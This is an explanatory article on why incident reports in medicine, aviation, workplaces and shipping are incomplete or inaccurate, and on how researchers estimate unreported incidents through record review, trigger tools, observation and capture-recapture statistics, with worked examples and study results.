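# Completeness and accuracy of incident reporting in medicine, transport, industry and AI development

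## What is an incident report, and what would make a set of reports complete?

An incident report is an account of an event that did harm, or could have, filed by a person or organisation that judged it worth reporting. Airlines, hospitals, railways and factories have collected these reports for decades, and companies that develop artificial intelligence now keep incident records too. The aim is to learn what goes wrong before it happens again with worse results. How well that works depends on how many of the events are reported and how accurately.

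An *incident* is any event that harmed, or could have harmed, people, property or systems. A *near miss* is an incident that could have caused harm but did not. In medicine, an *adverse event* is harm caused by a patient's care rather than by the illness. Many adverse events result from errors, but some do not, as when a correctly prescribed drug triggers an allergy nobody knew about. US aviation investigators call an occurrence an "accident" only if it kills or seriously injures someone or substantially damages the aircraft. They use "incident" for lesser events that affect or could affect safety, whereas the broader definition above covers both.

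A *log* is a record that a system makes automatically as it runs, whether or not anything goes wrong. An airliner's flight data recorder keeps one. If the pilot later writes an account of a bad moment on the same flight, that account is an incident report. The log records the moment without anyone having to judge it worth recording, though somebody still has to look at the log afterwards. Despite its name, the "OSHA log" that US employers keep for the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the workplace safety regulator, is in substance a set of incident reports that a person fills in by hand.

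### Kinds of reporting system

NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) traces the best-known voluntary system, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), to the crash of TWA Flight 514, which hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport in Virginia in December 1974. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same clearance and narrowly missed the same mountain, but they told only their own company. In the United States, the Institute of Medicine's *To Err Is Human* (2000) spurred hospital reporting. It recommended a nationwide mandatory system for deaths and serious harm, alongside voluntary systems, and led to a series of new patient safety programmes, according to the Institute's *Patient Safety* (2004).

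A *mandatory* system, which is mainly meant to hold organisations accountable, requires them to report a defined list of events, usually the most serious, to an authority that can investigate and impose penalties. A *voluntary* system lets people or organisations decide whether to report, and mostly collects near misses and minor harm so that others can learn from them. The Institute of Medicine thought one system would struggle to serve both purposes and wanted separate systems. It also described an intermediate arrangement, used by OSHA, in which employers must keep injury records in a standard format but hand them over only when an inspector visits or a government survey selects the employer.

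Whether a system is *confidential* is a separate choice from whether it is mandatory. *Patient Safety and Quality*, a handbook for nurses, describes a survey of hospital leaders in six US states, some with mandatory confidential systems, some with mandatory non-confidential systems, and some with voluntary ones. Johnson (2003), in *Motivations for Incident Reporting*, distinguishes three policies. An open system reveals who reported, a confidential one tells only a few trusted people, and an anonymous one tells nobody, so nobody can go back and ask the reporter what happened. His example of confidentiality is CIRAS, a British railway scheme. Its investigators interview the reporter in person or by telephone, never ring the workplace, return the original form without copying it, and remove identifying details before the report goes on for further analysis.

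ASRS is confidential in this sense, and its independence also matters. The system began under the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, and moved to NASA because pilots were reluctant to report their own incidents to the body that could punish them. The FAA still pays for it and offers limited immunity from enforcement to people who file within 10 days of the incident.

### Completeness, capture rate and accuracy

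The *completeness* of a set of reports is the share of all incidents of a defined kind that have a report:

completeness = incidents with a report ÷ all incidents of that kind

Whether a set of reports is complete depends on the kind of event it is meant to cover. ASRS does not process reports of accidents or crimes, which it passes to other agencies, so its files are not incomplete because they lack crashes. A narrow definition can also make a record look better than it is. At one aircraft engine plant, 27% of the workforce visited the plant clinic with lower back pain within a year, but only 2.3% of workers lost work time because of it. A record of lost-time injuries there could be complete and still include only a small fraction of the back trouble.

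The denominator is hard to determine because it includes incidents that nobody reported, and we can't count those by studying the reports. Colorado's mandatory hospital programme received 17 reports in its first two years, and ten years later it was receiving more than 1,000. We can't tell from the reports alone whether incidents had become more common or hospitals were reporting more of them. Presumably the hospitals had not become vastly more dangerous, but that judgement relies on background knowledge about hospitals.

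Less extreme changes in the number of reports are harder to interpret. ASRS received 107,879 reports in 2019 and 65,656 in 2020, a fall of 39%, which Hooey (2021), in *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, attributes to reduced flying during the pandemic. That surely explains most of the fall, but we can't tell from the totals whether the people who did fly also became more or less willing to report. The same ambiguity has led to a dispute over injury rates in American workplaces, which officially dropped dramatically in the 1990s. Azaroff, Lax and colleagues, in *Wounding the Messenger*, argue that insecure jobs and falling wages probably contributed to the apparent improvement by keeping some workers from reporting injuries.

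So the count of all incidents has to come from somewhere else. For deaths at work, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) built a separate source. Its *Examining the completeness of occupational injury and illness data* explains that doubts about whether a sample survey could count every death led to a census, which has run since 1992. Most incidents are less conspicuous than a death, so researchers usually settle for a *capture rate*, the share of incidents found by an independent method that also have a report. In one study of 16 semiconductor sites, researchers drew 416 cases at random from an industry health record system and found that 101 met OSHA's criteria for recording. The companies' OSHA logs contained 61 of those 101, a capture rate of 60%.

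A capture rate estimates completeness, and the estimate can be too high. An injury that never entered the health records at those sites is missing from both the 101 and the 61. If injuries missing from one record tend to be missing from the other too, true completeness is below 60%.

*Accuracy* is how closely a report matches what happened. A set of reports can be strong on accuracy and weak on completeness, or the reverse. The FAA notes, from comparisons with flight data recorders, that even senior pilots often misjudge how far an aircraft dropped in clear air turbulence. ASRS makes no general attempt to correct such errors, and NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns users that the agency does not verify or validate the reports. Sometimes the same practice makes reports both inaccurate and incomplete. Managers at a baseball cap factory added new injuries to the reports of old ones, which made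 those reports inaccurate and left the new injuries without reports of their own.

Missing reports matter when someone wants to measure a rate, identify a trend or be assured that a kind of event is rare. Other uses don't need a complete set. ASRS may warn the industry about a serious hazard after a single report, and Charlie Billings, who helped design the system, held that the value lay in studying the narratives rather than counting events.

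### Where events drop out

An incident becomes a usable record through several steps, and each step loses some cases. Somebody must notice the incident, recognise it as something to report, write it down and send it. The recipient must then keep the report and code it, which means sorting it into categories that others can search and count.

The most thorough description of such a chain comes from workplace injuries. Azaroff, Levenstein and Wegman (2002), in *Occupational Injury and Illness Surveillance*, adapted a model that Webb and colleagues had developed in Australia, in which each step is a "filter" that lets only some cases through. To enter the annual BLS injury survey, a case has to get through roughly this sequence:

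1. A worker perceives that she is hurt or ill, and that work is the cause.
2. She decides that telling her supervisor is worth it, and does so.
3. The supervisor accepts the problem as a legitimate, work-related one.
4. The case leads to a day off, restricted duties or medical treatment.
5. The supervisor enters it in the OSHA log.
6. The BLS survey happens to sample that log.

Their paper traces three other routes in the same way: compensation claims for lost wages, medical bills charged to compensation insurance, and doctors' reports to state agencies. These routes have different filters, so a case missing from one source can appear in another. For example, a doctor's report does not require the supervisor's agreement, but the doctor must connect the illness with the job.

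Azaroff and colleagues then collected what others had measured at the various filters. Noticing fails most readily for diseases that develop slowly or lack obvious symptoms. Recognition can fail even in front of a professional. In a review of 67 Massachusetts patients with new or reactivated asthma, 14 had asthma that came from their work; doctors had asked 2 of those 14 about their jobs, and had noted work-related symptoms in none. (Familiarity does similar damage in hospitals, where, as the Institute of Medicine observed, staff come to treat a device that malfunctions routinely as a normal risk and find ways to work around it.)

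The next step is deciding whether to tell anyone. Among 98 employees of several industrial facilities, more than 85% had work-related illnesses or injuries, and 30% had lost time or faced work restrictions because of them. Fear of discipline was one reason that fewer than 5% had officially reported a problem. *Underreporting of workers' injuries or illnesses and contributing factors* (Kyung, Lee and colleagues, 2023) later found twenty studies of this step in the United States alone.

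A legal duty to report does not guarantee that reports get sent. Michigan required all of its roughly 30,000 physicians to report occupational illness, but researchers who studied work-related asthma there between 1988 and 1994 estimated that only 0.7% of them did. In Massachusetts, researchers examined 358 compensation records of probable work-related carpal tunnel syndrome, a nerve disorder of the wrist, and could find the employer's first report to the state for only 47%. Of the reports they found, 60% had no industry code or one that meant "unclassifiable", so a count of cases by industry would have missed them.

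The last step, keeping, is easy to forget because it comes after the reporter's part is done. At ASRS, two analysts read each report within three to five days. The staff then remove identifying details, combine reports from different people about the same event, and code the result. According to FAA's *Business Rules*, less than 20% of submitted reports enter the database. The share also varies by subject. According to Hooey, ASRS gave full processing to every report on hazardous materials and on drones, under arrangements with particular FAA offices. If a search of the database finds many drone incidents, that may be partly because ASRS fully processed every drone report.

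None of these figures should be multiplied together, since they come from different workplaces, illnesses and decades. What the chain does to a single body of incidents is easier to see with invented numbers. Suppose 1,000 incidents happen in a hospital, and that each percentage below applies to the incidents that survived the step before:

| Step | Share that passes | Incidents remaining | Incidents lost |
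|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed | 80% | 800 | 200 |
| Recognised as reportable | 60% | 480 | 320 |
| Written up | 70% | 336 | 144 |
| Sent | 90% | 302 | 34 |

About 30% of the incidents arrive (0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.302). A manager who saw only one of these percentages might ask for some extra training and do nothing more. For 90% of incidents to arrive, each step would have to pass more than 97% if all four passed the same share.

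The example also shows why two accurate studies of one hospital can disagree. A researcher who compares written forms with forms received will get 90%. One who asks staff how often they reported the incidents they recognised as reportable will get 63%, and one who could observe every incident would get 30%. The first two figures are higher because they leave out many of the incidents lost at earlier stages. The stage also matters when improving reporting. A better electronic form that gets every written report sent raises the share of all incidents reported only from 30% to 34%, while training that raises recognition from 60% to 80% increases it to 40%.

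The arithmetic treats each incident as having one path into the record, and some have more. If a pilot and a controller both witness an event, and each has an independent 30% chance of filing a report, the chance that at least one arrives is 51%. (Independence is generous, since an event that one of them overlooks may well be one that the other overlooks too.)

A more serious simplification is applying the same percentages to every incident, because severe incidents are more likely to get through than minor ones. Webb and colleagues wrote that unless every filter lets everything through, "the injuries detected at successive levels will be fewer and more severe". Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 incidents are severe, and that severe incidents pass each of the four steps 90% of the time and minor ones 70%. About 66 severe and 216 minor incidents would then reach the hospital's files. The overall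 share is 28%, much as before, but severe incidents make up 23% of those on file, compared with 10% of those that happened.

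## How do researchers find the incidents nobody reported?

Researchers look for unreported incidents in evidence that exists whether or not anyone filed a report, such as patients' records, billing codes, recorder data or the memories of people who were there. Sometimes they watch the work themselves. They use the incidents they find as the *reference standard* for calculating a capture rate, though this standard is also incomplete. Most of the comparisons below come from hospitals.

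### Reading patients' records

The classic form of record review takes its name from the Harvard Medical Practice Study, which examined the records of patients in New York hospitals in 1984. It began as a medicolegal project, interested in negligence, and later researchers adapted it to study safety. It has two stages:

1. A trained nurse reads the whole record, with no time limit, looking for any of 18 broad criteria, such as an unplanned return to the operating room or an infection acquired in hospital. She describes any possible adverse event and passes the record on.
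2. Physicians, usually two working independently, decide whether the patient came to harm and whether care caused it. They score causation from one to six, and a score of four or more (care was more likely than not the cause) makes it an adverse event. They also rate how serious it was and whether anyone could have prevented it.

The original definition of an adverse event covered only harm that lengthened the hospital stay, left the patient disabled at discharge or caused death, and reviewers generally counted only the worst event per patient. These limits partly explain why the Harvard study and a later one in Utah and Colorado found adverse events in fewer than 4% of admissions.

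Record review takes skilled reviewers a lot of time, and they can't find what nobody wrote down. If a nurse gives the wrong dose without noticing, the chart will show the right dose. Reviewers also know how each case ended, which can make harm look more preventable than it was.

### Trigger tools

The Institute for Healthcare Improvement, a Massachusetts organisation, developed the Global Trigger Tool in 2003 to reduce the reading. A *trigger* is a clue in the record that harm may have occurred. Naloxone, for example, reverses the effects of opioids, so a dose of it may mean that staff had given a patient too much morphine. The review goes like this:

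1. The hospital draws a small random sample of completed records, typically ten every two weeks.
2. Two reviewers, usually nurses or pharmacists, separately scan each record for 54 triggers, for at most 20 minutes.
3. Where they find a trigger, they read the relevant part closely and decide whether the patient came to harm.
4. They settle their differences, and a physician, who generally doesn't read the record, checks their findings and has the final say.

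The tool's definition of harm is broader than Harvard's. It includes temporary harm that needed only extra monitoring or treatment, and reviewers count every such event. The original version leaves out harm from care that staff failed to give. Its designers wanted hospitals to track their own rates over time, and small samples are enough for that.

Reviews can take longer than the 20-minute limit. Pierdevara, Porcel-Gálvez and Eiras (2025), in *Adverse events identified by a trigger tool as indicators of patient safety*, reported an average of 27.4 minutes per case on Portuguese internal medicine wards. The 360 patients had an average age of 75 and had spent about 27 days each in hospital. Reviewing all 360 cases at that pace takes about 164 hours.

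### Two reviews of the same 350 admissions

Since the two methods normally use different definitions, we can't tell from their published rates which one finds more adverse events. Unbeck, Schildmeijer and colleagues (2013), in *Is detection of adverse events affected by record review methodology?*, applied both methods to the same records, using the same definition. They drew 350 admissions at random from the 3,701 at a Swedish orthopaedic department in 2009, and assigned each method a separate team of one nurse and two physicians. The definition covered any unintended harm from care, including harm from omissions, whether or not it prolonged the stay.

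Together the teams found 160 adverse events in 105 of the 350 records. Working alone, the Harvard team found 151 (94%) and the trigger team found 99 (62%). In a final round, physicians on each team considered the events that only the other team had found, which raised the totals to 155 and 137. The trigger team therefore accepted most of the events it had missed.

The time limit could account for only five of the missed events. The Harvard nurse took a median of three minutes per record, against eight for the trigger team. These were short stays with little paperwork, and looking for the 53 triggers in the Swedish version may take longer than simply reading the record. She also knew orthopaedics and the hospital's computer system. The trigger team had long experience with its tool but came from other specialties, and its members who were new to the computer system got an hour's training in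 it. Its physicians were also less willing to count minor harm, such as a drip that leaked into the surrounding tissue, because it often needed no treatment. Because only one team used each method, we can't tell how much of the gap came from the methods and how much from the people.

Both nurses spent much of their effort on false alarms. About 40% of the Harvard criteria and about 30% of the triggers they found pointed to an adverse event. The trigger for anti-nausea medicine came up 74 times and pointed to one event, whereas 25 of the 33 pressure ulcer triggers pointed to an event.

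### Screening data by computer

A computer can search every patient's data for signs of harm, while human reviewers can usually check only a sample. The simplest searches, such as the Patient Safety Indicators from a US government health research agency, use the diagnosis codes that hospitals assign at discharge, largely for billing. More advanced searches use clinical data while the patient is still in hospital. Classen built an early system of this kind at LDS Hospital in Salt Lake City, which checked all patients over 18 months for signals of drug harm, such as an order to stop a medicine suddenly. Someone still has to investigate each signal, but that takes far less time than reading every chart. The programs miss harm that doesn't show up in the data or that nobody wrote a rule to detect.

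Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011), in *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten*, compared discharge codes, voluntary reports and the Global Trigger Tool on 795 patients who had been in one of three large American hospitals in October 2004. All three hospitals had well-established safety programmes. Together, the three methods found 393 adverse events. At one hospital ("hospital A"), a separate physician-led team also reviewed everything on file about the patients, including their health histories and financial records, to provide an independent reference. The researchers also tried a broader set of discharge codes, developed in Utah and Missouri, at this hospital.

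| Method | Events found, three hospitals | Share of patients with an adverse event whom the method identified, hospital A |
|---|---|---|
| Global Trigger Tool | 354 | 94.9% |
| Patient Safety Indicators | 35 | 5.8% |
| Utah/Missouri codes | used only at hospital A | 46.6% |
| Voluntary reports | 4 | 0% |

The first column favours the trigger tool, because the tool itself found 354 of the 393 events in the reference total. Hospital A is a better test, because other people compiled the reference there and had more material to read. They still relied on records, however, and Classen and colleagues thought the true rates were probably higher. All of them had some affiliation with the institute that created the tool, and the institute paid for part of the study.

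The figures 354, 35 and 4 add up to exactly 393. Perhaps no two methods found the same event, but the researchers may instead have credited each event to just one method, in which case staff may have reported more than four of the events. Even so, staff at hospital A had reported none of the patients whom the full review identified.

Clinical data are better than billing codes for finding incidents, at least those involving drugs. Jha, Kuperman and colleagues (1998), in *Identifying Adverse Drug Events*, compared a computer-based monitor with chart review and with voluntary reports that they had encouraged staff to make. Of the 617 adverse drug events found by the three methods, chart review identified 65%, the monitor 45% and voluntary reports 4%. Chart review and the monitor both found only 12% of the events, so each found many that the other missed. Presumably this is partly because they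 use different evidence. A program that checks laboratory values can detect a failing kidney, but it will miss a patient's confusion if it is recorded only in the nurse's notes.

### Watching the work

Direct observation can find errors that a nurse didn't notice and that no chart records. In studies of medication errors, an observer accompanies the nurse on a medicine round, writes down what each patient receives, and later compares each dose with the prescriber's order. *Medication errors observed in 36 health care facilities* (Barker, Flynn and colleagues, 2002) defined an error as a dose that differed from the order, which leaves little room for judgement.

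Flynn and colleagues (2002) tested direct observation against chart review and incident reports in 36 hospitals and nursing facilities in Colorado and Georgia. They could compare all three methods for 2,556 doses, in which a research pharmacist independently confirmed 457 errors. Observers caught 300 of these, chart reviewers found 17, and the incident reports contained one. Chart review finds so few because staff usually chart a wrong dose as if it were correct. Observers missed about a third of the errors even though they were watching for them.

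The *Systematic review of medication safety assessment methods* shows the same pattern in 28 comparisons from 2000 to 2009. Observers found the most drug-related problems, and incident reports contained the fewest. However, incident reports generally had higher specificity, meaning fewer false alarms.

Observation takes a lot of staff time, because the observer learns only about the hours spent watching. It suits errors that occur in a sizeable share of doses, but is impractical for an event that happens twice a year. People may also take more care when someone is watching them. Comparing the dose with the order misses prescribing errors. If the doctor prescribed the wrong drug and the nurse gave it as ordered, the observer counts a correct dose. The observer also doesn't usually learn whether an error harmed the patient, so observers often count errors while record reviewers count injuries.

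### Asking the people involved

Surveys and interviews can uncover incidents that left no written trace, such as injuries that employees never officially reported. Respondents largely decide what counts as an incident, even though the researcher chooses the questions. Questionnaires cost little per person, and interviews cost rather more. Both methods capture only what people noticed, remember and are willing to tell. A patient knows about a fall but may never learn of a wrong dose, and patients who died can't be interviewed.

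Different people also give different accounts of the same ward. *Identifying medication misadventures* followed 133 consecutive admissions to an American teaching hospital over eight weeks. The researchers asked the junior doctors at their morning conference, the nurses at shift change and the patients at discharge, and reviewed the records. Agreement among the four sources was poor, which is a good reason to ask more than one group.

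US government inspectors tried five screening methods on 278 hospital stays by patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. According to Relias Media's *OIG 'state of the union'*, the methods were patient interviews, nurses' reviews of records, two analyses of billing data and the hospitals' own incident reports. The hospitals apparently had no internal report for 112 of the 120 events in the study, including some deaths and permanent disabilities.

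### Instrument data

In aviation, researchers and airlines can find unreported incidents in the flight data recorder's log of values such as speed, altitude and acceleration. Many airlines copy these data after routine flights and run software that flags any flight on which a value crossed a preset limit, for instance because the plane descended very steeply just before landing. An analyst then examines the flagged stretch and decides whether it shows a real incident, a faulty sensor or a sensible response to the weather. Once the equipment and analysts are paid for, checking another flight costs very little.

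Flight recorders are good for measuring things that people judge badly, such as how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence, but much less useful for finding out what the crew believed or intended. Two pilots who misunderstand a clearance but fly smoothly may not cross any of the limits that flag a flight for review, and then nobody will look at that flight unless they report it. If an airline relaxes a limit, it will also find fewer "incidents" even though its pilots fly the same way.

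### How well reviewers agree

With every method that relies on judgement, a different reviewer might have reached a different answer. Researchers usually measure this with *kappa*, which compares two reviewers' agreement with what they would have reached by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two reviewers each find harm in 30% of records. If they were both guessing at that rate, they would still agree on 58% of records (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7). If they agree on 85%, kappa is (0.85 − 0.58) ÷ 0.42, or about 0.64. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means agreement no better than guessing.

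That invented pair is close to typical. *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool* (Kannukene, Orrego and colleagues, 2023) cites a systematic review in which reviewers using the Global Trigger Tool agreed 83% to 94% of the time. The average kappa was 0.65, with individual studies ranging from 0.34 to 0.89. The same review found no studies of the tool's validity, meaning whether the events reviewers agreed on were really adverse events and whether they had found them all. Two reviewers with the same training may well overlook the same events.

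The Swedish study shows that agreement within a team is weak evidence that the team's count is accurate. When both physicians on a team judged the same record, they initially agreed about whether care had caused the harm in 93% of cases on the Harvard team and 88% on the trigger team, yet one team found 151 events and the other 99.

Rates from different hospitals vary far more than that. *Variation in detected adverse events using trigger tools* (Eggenschwiler, Rutjes and colleagues, 2022) combined 54 studies covering 194,470 admissions in 26 countries. The rates ranged from 2.5 to 140 adverse events per 100 admissions (a patient can have more than one). The pooled average was 30, but the prediction interval, the range expected to contain a new study's result, was 5.4 to 164.7. With that much spread, the average is almost no help to a hospital in working out what its own rate should be.

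Some of the variation must reflect real differences in harm, because some patients are frailer than others. Studies whose patients had an average age over 70 found 63.7 events per 100 admissions, compared with 25.9 in studies of younger groups. But the reviewers seem to matter at least as much. Studies with experienced reviewers found 40.9 events per 100 admissions, compared with 12.4 in studies with inexperienced reviewers. Studies that defined harm more broadly than the Institute for Healthcare Improvement found 55.3, compared with 29.0 in studies with definitions like the institute's. Eggenschwiler and colleagues couldn't separate these influences because many studies left out basic details, and more than two thirds didn't say whether they had counted events from before admission or after discharge. So a hospital that finds 40 events per 100 admissions may be more dangerous than one that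 finds 15, or it may just have better reviewers. Comparing a hospital's rate with its own past rates is more reliable, provided the same team does the reviewing.

### A capture rate depends on what the reports are compared with

None of these methods finds everything, and researchers haven't agreed on which is best. The US health department's inspectors surveyed the options in 2008 and found none of them optimal, according to a summary by the law firm Foley & Lardner. *Detection of medication-related problems in hospital practice* (Manias, 2013) compared seven methods and concluded that the evidence was too thin to favour any one for routine use.

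The method used to find errors can greatly change the capture rate. In Flynn's study, the incident reports contained one of the 457 errors that the pharmacist confirmed, a capture rate of 0.2%. Chart review alone would have found only 17 errors, so the same single report could have given a capture rate of 6%, even though the reporting was no better.

The same thing happens when researchers test one detection method against another. In Jha's study the computer monitor found 45% of all the known adverse drug events. Measured only against the events that chart reviewers found, it would have scored about 18% (12 ÷ 65). Turn the comparison round, with the monitor as the reference, and chart review scores about 27% (12 ÷ 45) instead of 65%. Even the higher figures are probably too generous, because the 617 events exclude any that all three methods missed. (Researchers can sometimes estimate how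 many those are from the overlap between lists, a technique called capture-recapture.)

How researchers define an incident matters as much as how they search for it. Of the 155 events that the Swedish Harvard team finally accepted, 120 caused minimal harm, with recovery within a month. If, hypothetically, staff had reported 14 of the 155, all of them among the 35 more serious events, the capture rate would be 9% for all adverse events and 40% for the serious ones. We therefore can't interpret a figure such as "staff report 9% of adverse events" without knowing who searched for the events, where they looked and what they agreed to count.

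## How can two incomplete lists show how many incidents are missing from both?

When two people search separately for the same kind of incident, the less their lists overlap, the more incidents both have probably missed. Capture-recapture uses this overlap to estimate how many incidents are missing from both lists. According to Gjertsen, Lund and Wergeland (2022), in *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, a Dane named Petersen first tried the method in the 1890s, on the plaice in a fjord. In the animal version, a biologist catches some fish, marks them, puts them back and fishes again. The share of marked fish in the second catch is roughly the share of the whole population that was in the first catch. With incidents, being on the first list takes the place of the mark.

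### From the overlap to the total

Suppose that N incidents happened, that list A contains n1 of them and list B contains n2, and that m are on both. If being on list B makes an incident neither more nor less likely to be on list A, then A should contain the same share of B's incidents as of all incidents:

m ÷ n2 = n1 ÷ N

Solving for N gives the *Lincoln-Petersen estimate*:

N = n1 × n2 ÷ m

The left side of the first equation is list A's capture rate with list B as the reference standard. So anyone who treats a capture rate as an estimate of completeness is relying on this assumption.

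Say a hospital has 400 incidents in its reporting system and 300 in its file of patient complaints, with 150 in both. The estimated total is 400 × 300 ÷ 150 = 800 incidents, so the reports contain 50% of the total and the complaints 37.5%. Together the two lists contain 550 different incidents, or 69% of the estimated total, which leaves an estimated 250 on neither list.

When the overlap is small, the formula tends to give too high a total, and when there is no overlap it gives no answer at all. Chapman's correction deals with both problems:

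N = (n1 + 1) × (n2 + 1) ÷ (m + 1) − 1

For the hospital this gives 798, with a 95% confidence interval of about 728 to 869. But the correction can't make up for a lack of data. *The incidence of construction site injuries to women in Delhi* had one list of five women's deaths and another of two, with no death on both. Chapman's formula gives 6 × 3 ÷ 1 − 1 = 17 deaths, with an interval from 7 to 662. These intervals allow only for chance, so they don't get wider if the assumptions behind the formula are wrong.

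### What the formula assumes

Both lists must draw on the same set of incidents, which statisticians call a *closed population*. For fish, this means no births, deaths or migration between catches. For incidents, it means both lists cover the same places and dates and use the same definition of an incident. Suppose 100 of the hospital's 400 reports describe near misses that patients never knew about. Nobody could have complained about those, so they can't match any complaint. Without them the estimate is 300 × 300 ÷ 150 = 600, and leaving them in raises it to 800. Entries for events that never happened inflate the estimate in the same way.

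Researchers must also match the lists correctly. If they fail to recognise 30 of the 150 shared incidents, perhaps because the dates differ, the overlap falls to 120 and the estimate rises to 1,000. Each missed match makes one incident look like two, each on only one list, and a smaller overlap implies that more incidents are missing from both. False matches, which treat two different incidents as the same one, lower the estimate.

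The lists must be independent, but they often aren't, because people pass information on. When someone dies at work in Norway, the police cooperate with the labour inspectors, and a forensic institute working for the police may write the death certificate. These contacts make a death on one list more likely to appear on the other, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. If workers who have told the insurer feel no need to tell anyone else, the lists can overlap too little, which makes the estimate too high.

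Two lists can't show which of these has happened, because they give only three counts (A only, B only, both) and there are four unknowns: the total, the coverage of each list and the strength of the dependence. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size (2021)* explains that researchers have to assume some form of independence between lists to get an estimate.

Finally, the method assumes that every incident has the same chance of getting onto a given list. This is the least realistic assumption, since severe incidents are much easier to notice than minor ones.

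### When both lists favour severe incidents

Suppose 1,000 incidents happen, half of them severe. List A catches severe incidents with probability 0.7 and list B with probability 0.5, while each catches minor ones with probability 0.1. On average, the lists would look like this:

| | Incidents | On list A | On list B | On both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 500 | 350 | 250 | 175 |
| Minor | 500 | 50 | 50 | 5 |
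| All | 1,000 | 400 | 300 | 180 |

The formula gives 400 × 300 ÷ 180, or about 667 incidents, which is a third below the true total. List A therefore appears to be 60% complete when it is 40% complete. The estimate is too low because an incident on list A is probably severe, which makes it more likely than average to be on list B too. This happens even though nobody copied anything from one list to the other and the lists are independent among incidents of the same severity.

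Most pairs of incident lists probably err in this direction, since different people tend to overlook the same incidents. But if one list is best at catching falls and the other at catching drug errors, the overlap will be too small. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity (2024)* warns that wrongly assuming equal chances can bias the estimate in arbitrary ways.

One remedy is to make a separate estimate for each group. In the example, this gives 350 × 250 ÷ 175 = 500 severe incidents and 50 × 50 ÷ 5 = 500 minor ones, both of which are correct. However, the estimate for minor incidents depends on just five matches. Four matches would give 625, and six would give about 417. Grouping also works only for differences that somebody recorded.

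Another remedy is to make one of the lists a random sample, since only one list has to be equally likely to include every incident. If list B came from a check that found 30% of incidents whatever their severity, it would still contain 300, of which 120 would also be on list A. The formula would then give 1,000, even though severe incidents would still be over-represented on list A.

Errors can also cancel out. If researchers overlooked 60 of the 180 matches between the original lists, they would count 120 and arrive at the correct total of 1,000 by luck.

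### Three or more lists

With three lists there are seven possible patterns for the incidents we know about, such as "on A and C but not B", and researchers want to estimate how many fit the eighth pattern, on none. They usually fit a *log-linear model*. It predicts the logarithm of the number in each pattern by adding up a term for each list and, where needed, a term for each pair of lists that overlap more or less than chance would produce. If the model includes all three pairs, the estimate of the missing incidents is:

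(on all three × A only × B only × C only) ÷ (A and B only × A and C only × B and C only)

Gjertsen and colleagues tested both versions of the method on deaths from injuries at work in Norway from 2000 to 2003, excluding jobs at sea and in aviation. The labour inspectorate had 171 deaths and the national mortality register had 141, with 98 in common, which gives an estimate of 246. Pairing the inspectorate with the public compensation register (158 deaths, 102 in common) gives 265. The three registers together contained 241 different deaths, and the three-list formula puts the number missing from all of them at about 10:

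(56 × 27 × 14 × 27) ÷ (42 × 46 × 29) ≈ 10

A model without the pair terms gives 14. The researchers then checked a fourth register, run by insurance companies, and found five more deaths, bringing the known total to 246.

The researchers concluded that the method was highly valid. The result is encouraging, but the exact match with the first estimate is partly luck. The known total is a minimum, since the insurers' register covered only part of the market and some deaths may be missing from all four registers. The researchers had expected the registers to depend on each other but found no significant sign of it, though a test on 241 deaths could easily miss a modest dependence. Deaths are also the incidents most likely to reach every list, so we can't infer much from this result about how well the method works for bruises and near misses.

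Extra lists don't remove the need for assumptions. The three-list formula allows any pair of lists to be dependent, but it assumes that the dependence between two lists is the same whether or not an incident is on the third. *Recapture or Precapture?* (Jones, Hickman and colleagues, 2014) shows that this assumption will often be false when one organisation refers cases directly to another, and that the estimates can then be seriously wrong. The paper calls the referred cases "precaptured" because the second organisation didn't find them independently.

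*Chao's lower bound* is a more cautious approach that needs only two lists. If a incidents are on list A only and b are on list B only, it estimates that the number missing from both is at least:

(a + b)² ÷ (4 × m)

In the example with severe and minor incidents, a is 220 and b is 120, so the bound is 161 missing incidents and a total of 681. That total is slightly better than the Lincoln-Petersen estimate of 667, but still far below the true total of 1,000. The two methods give the same result when a and b are equal, and the bound is higher when they differ.

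Chao's formula allows for some incidents being harder to catch than others, but it assumes that the two lists are equally good at catching them. If they aren't, the "lower bound" can be much too high. If two independent lists contained 80% and 10% of 1,000 incidents, 80 incidents would be on both lists, 720 only on the first and 20 only on the second. Chao's formula would give a total of about 2,530, while Lincoln-Petersen would give the correct total of 1,000.

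### Ship accidents, 2005 to 2009

*Underreporting of maritime accidents to vessel accident databases* (Hassel, Asbjørnslett and Hole, 2011) compared the accident records of several *flag states*, the countries where ships are registered, with Sea-Web, a commercial database of the world's merchant ships. The method and counts below come from Hassel's 2010 master's thesis of the same title, which covers eight flag states.

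Hassel limited the comparison to commercial ships of more than 100 gross tons that were away from their berth. He counted six kinds of accident: sinking, fire or explosion, collision with another ship, contact with another object, running aground, and damage to the hull or machinery. These limits removed most of the entries the authorities sent him. Norway supplied 11,873 entries, of which 9,558 were workplace accidents, and only 596 remained in the end. Sweden had made separate entries for the engine failure, the grounding and the injuries in a single accident, so he combined them. He then matched the lists by hand, accepting dates up to 14 days apart if everything else agreed.

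| Flag | Authority's list | Sea-Web | On both | Total, Lincoln-Petersen | Total, Chao | Authority's completeness (Lincoln-Petersen / Chao) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 596 | 529 | 203 | 1,553 | 1,559 | 38% / 38% |
| Sweden | 333 | 109 | 86 | 422 | 568 | 79% / 59% |
| Denmark | 220 | 189 | 45 | 924 | 929 | 24% / 24% |
| United Kingdom | 1,428 | 401 | 229 | 2,501 | 3,652 | 57% / 39% |
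| United States | 2,362 | 632 | 135 | 11,058 | 16,600 | 21% / 14% |
| Canada | 722 | 608 | 454 | 967 | 974 | 75% / 74% |
| Netherlands | 342 | 304 | 71 | 1,464 | 1,469 | 23% / 23% |
| Greece (2009 only) | 24 | 109 | 12 | 218 | 369 | 11% / 7% |

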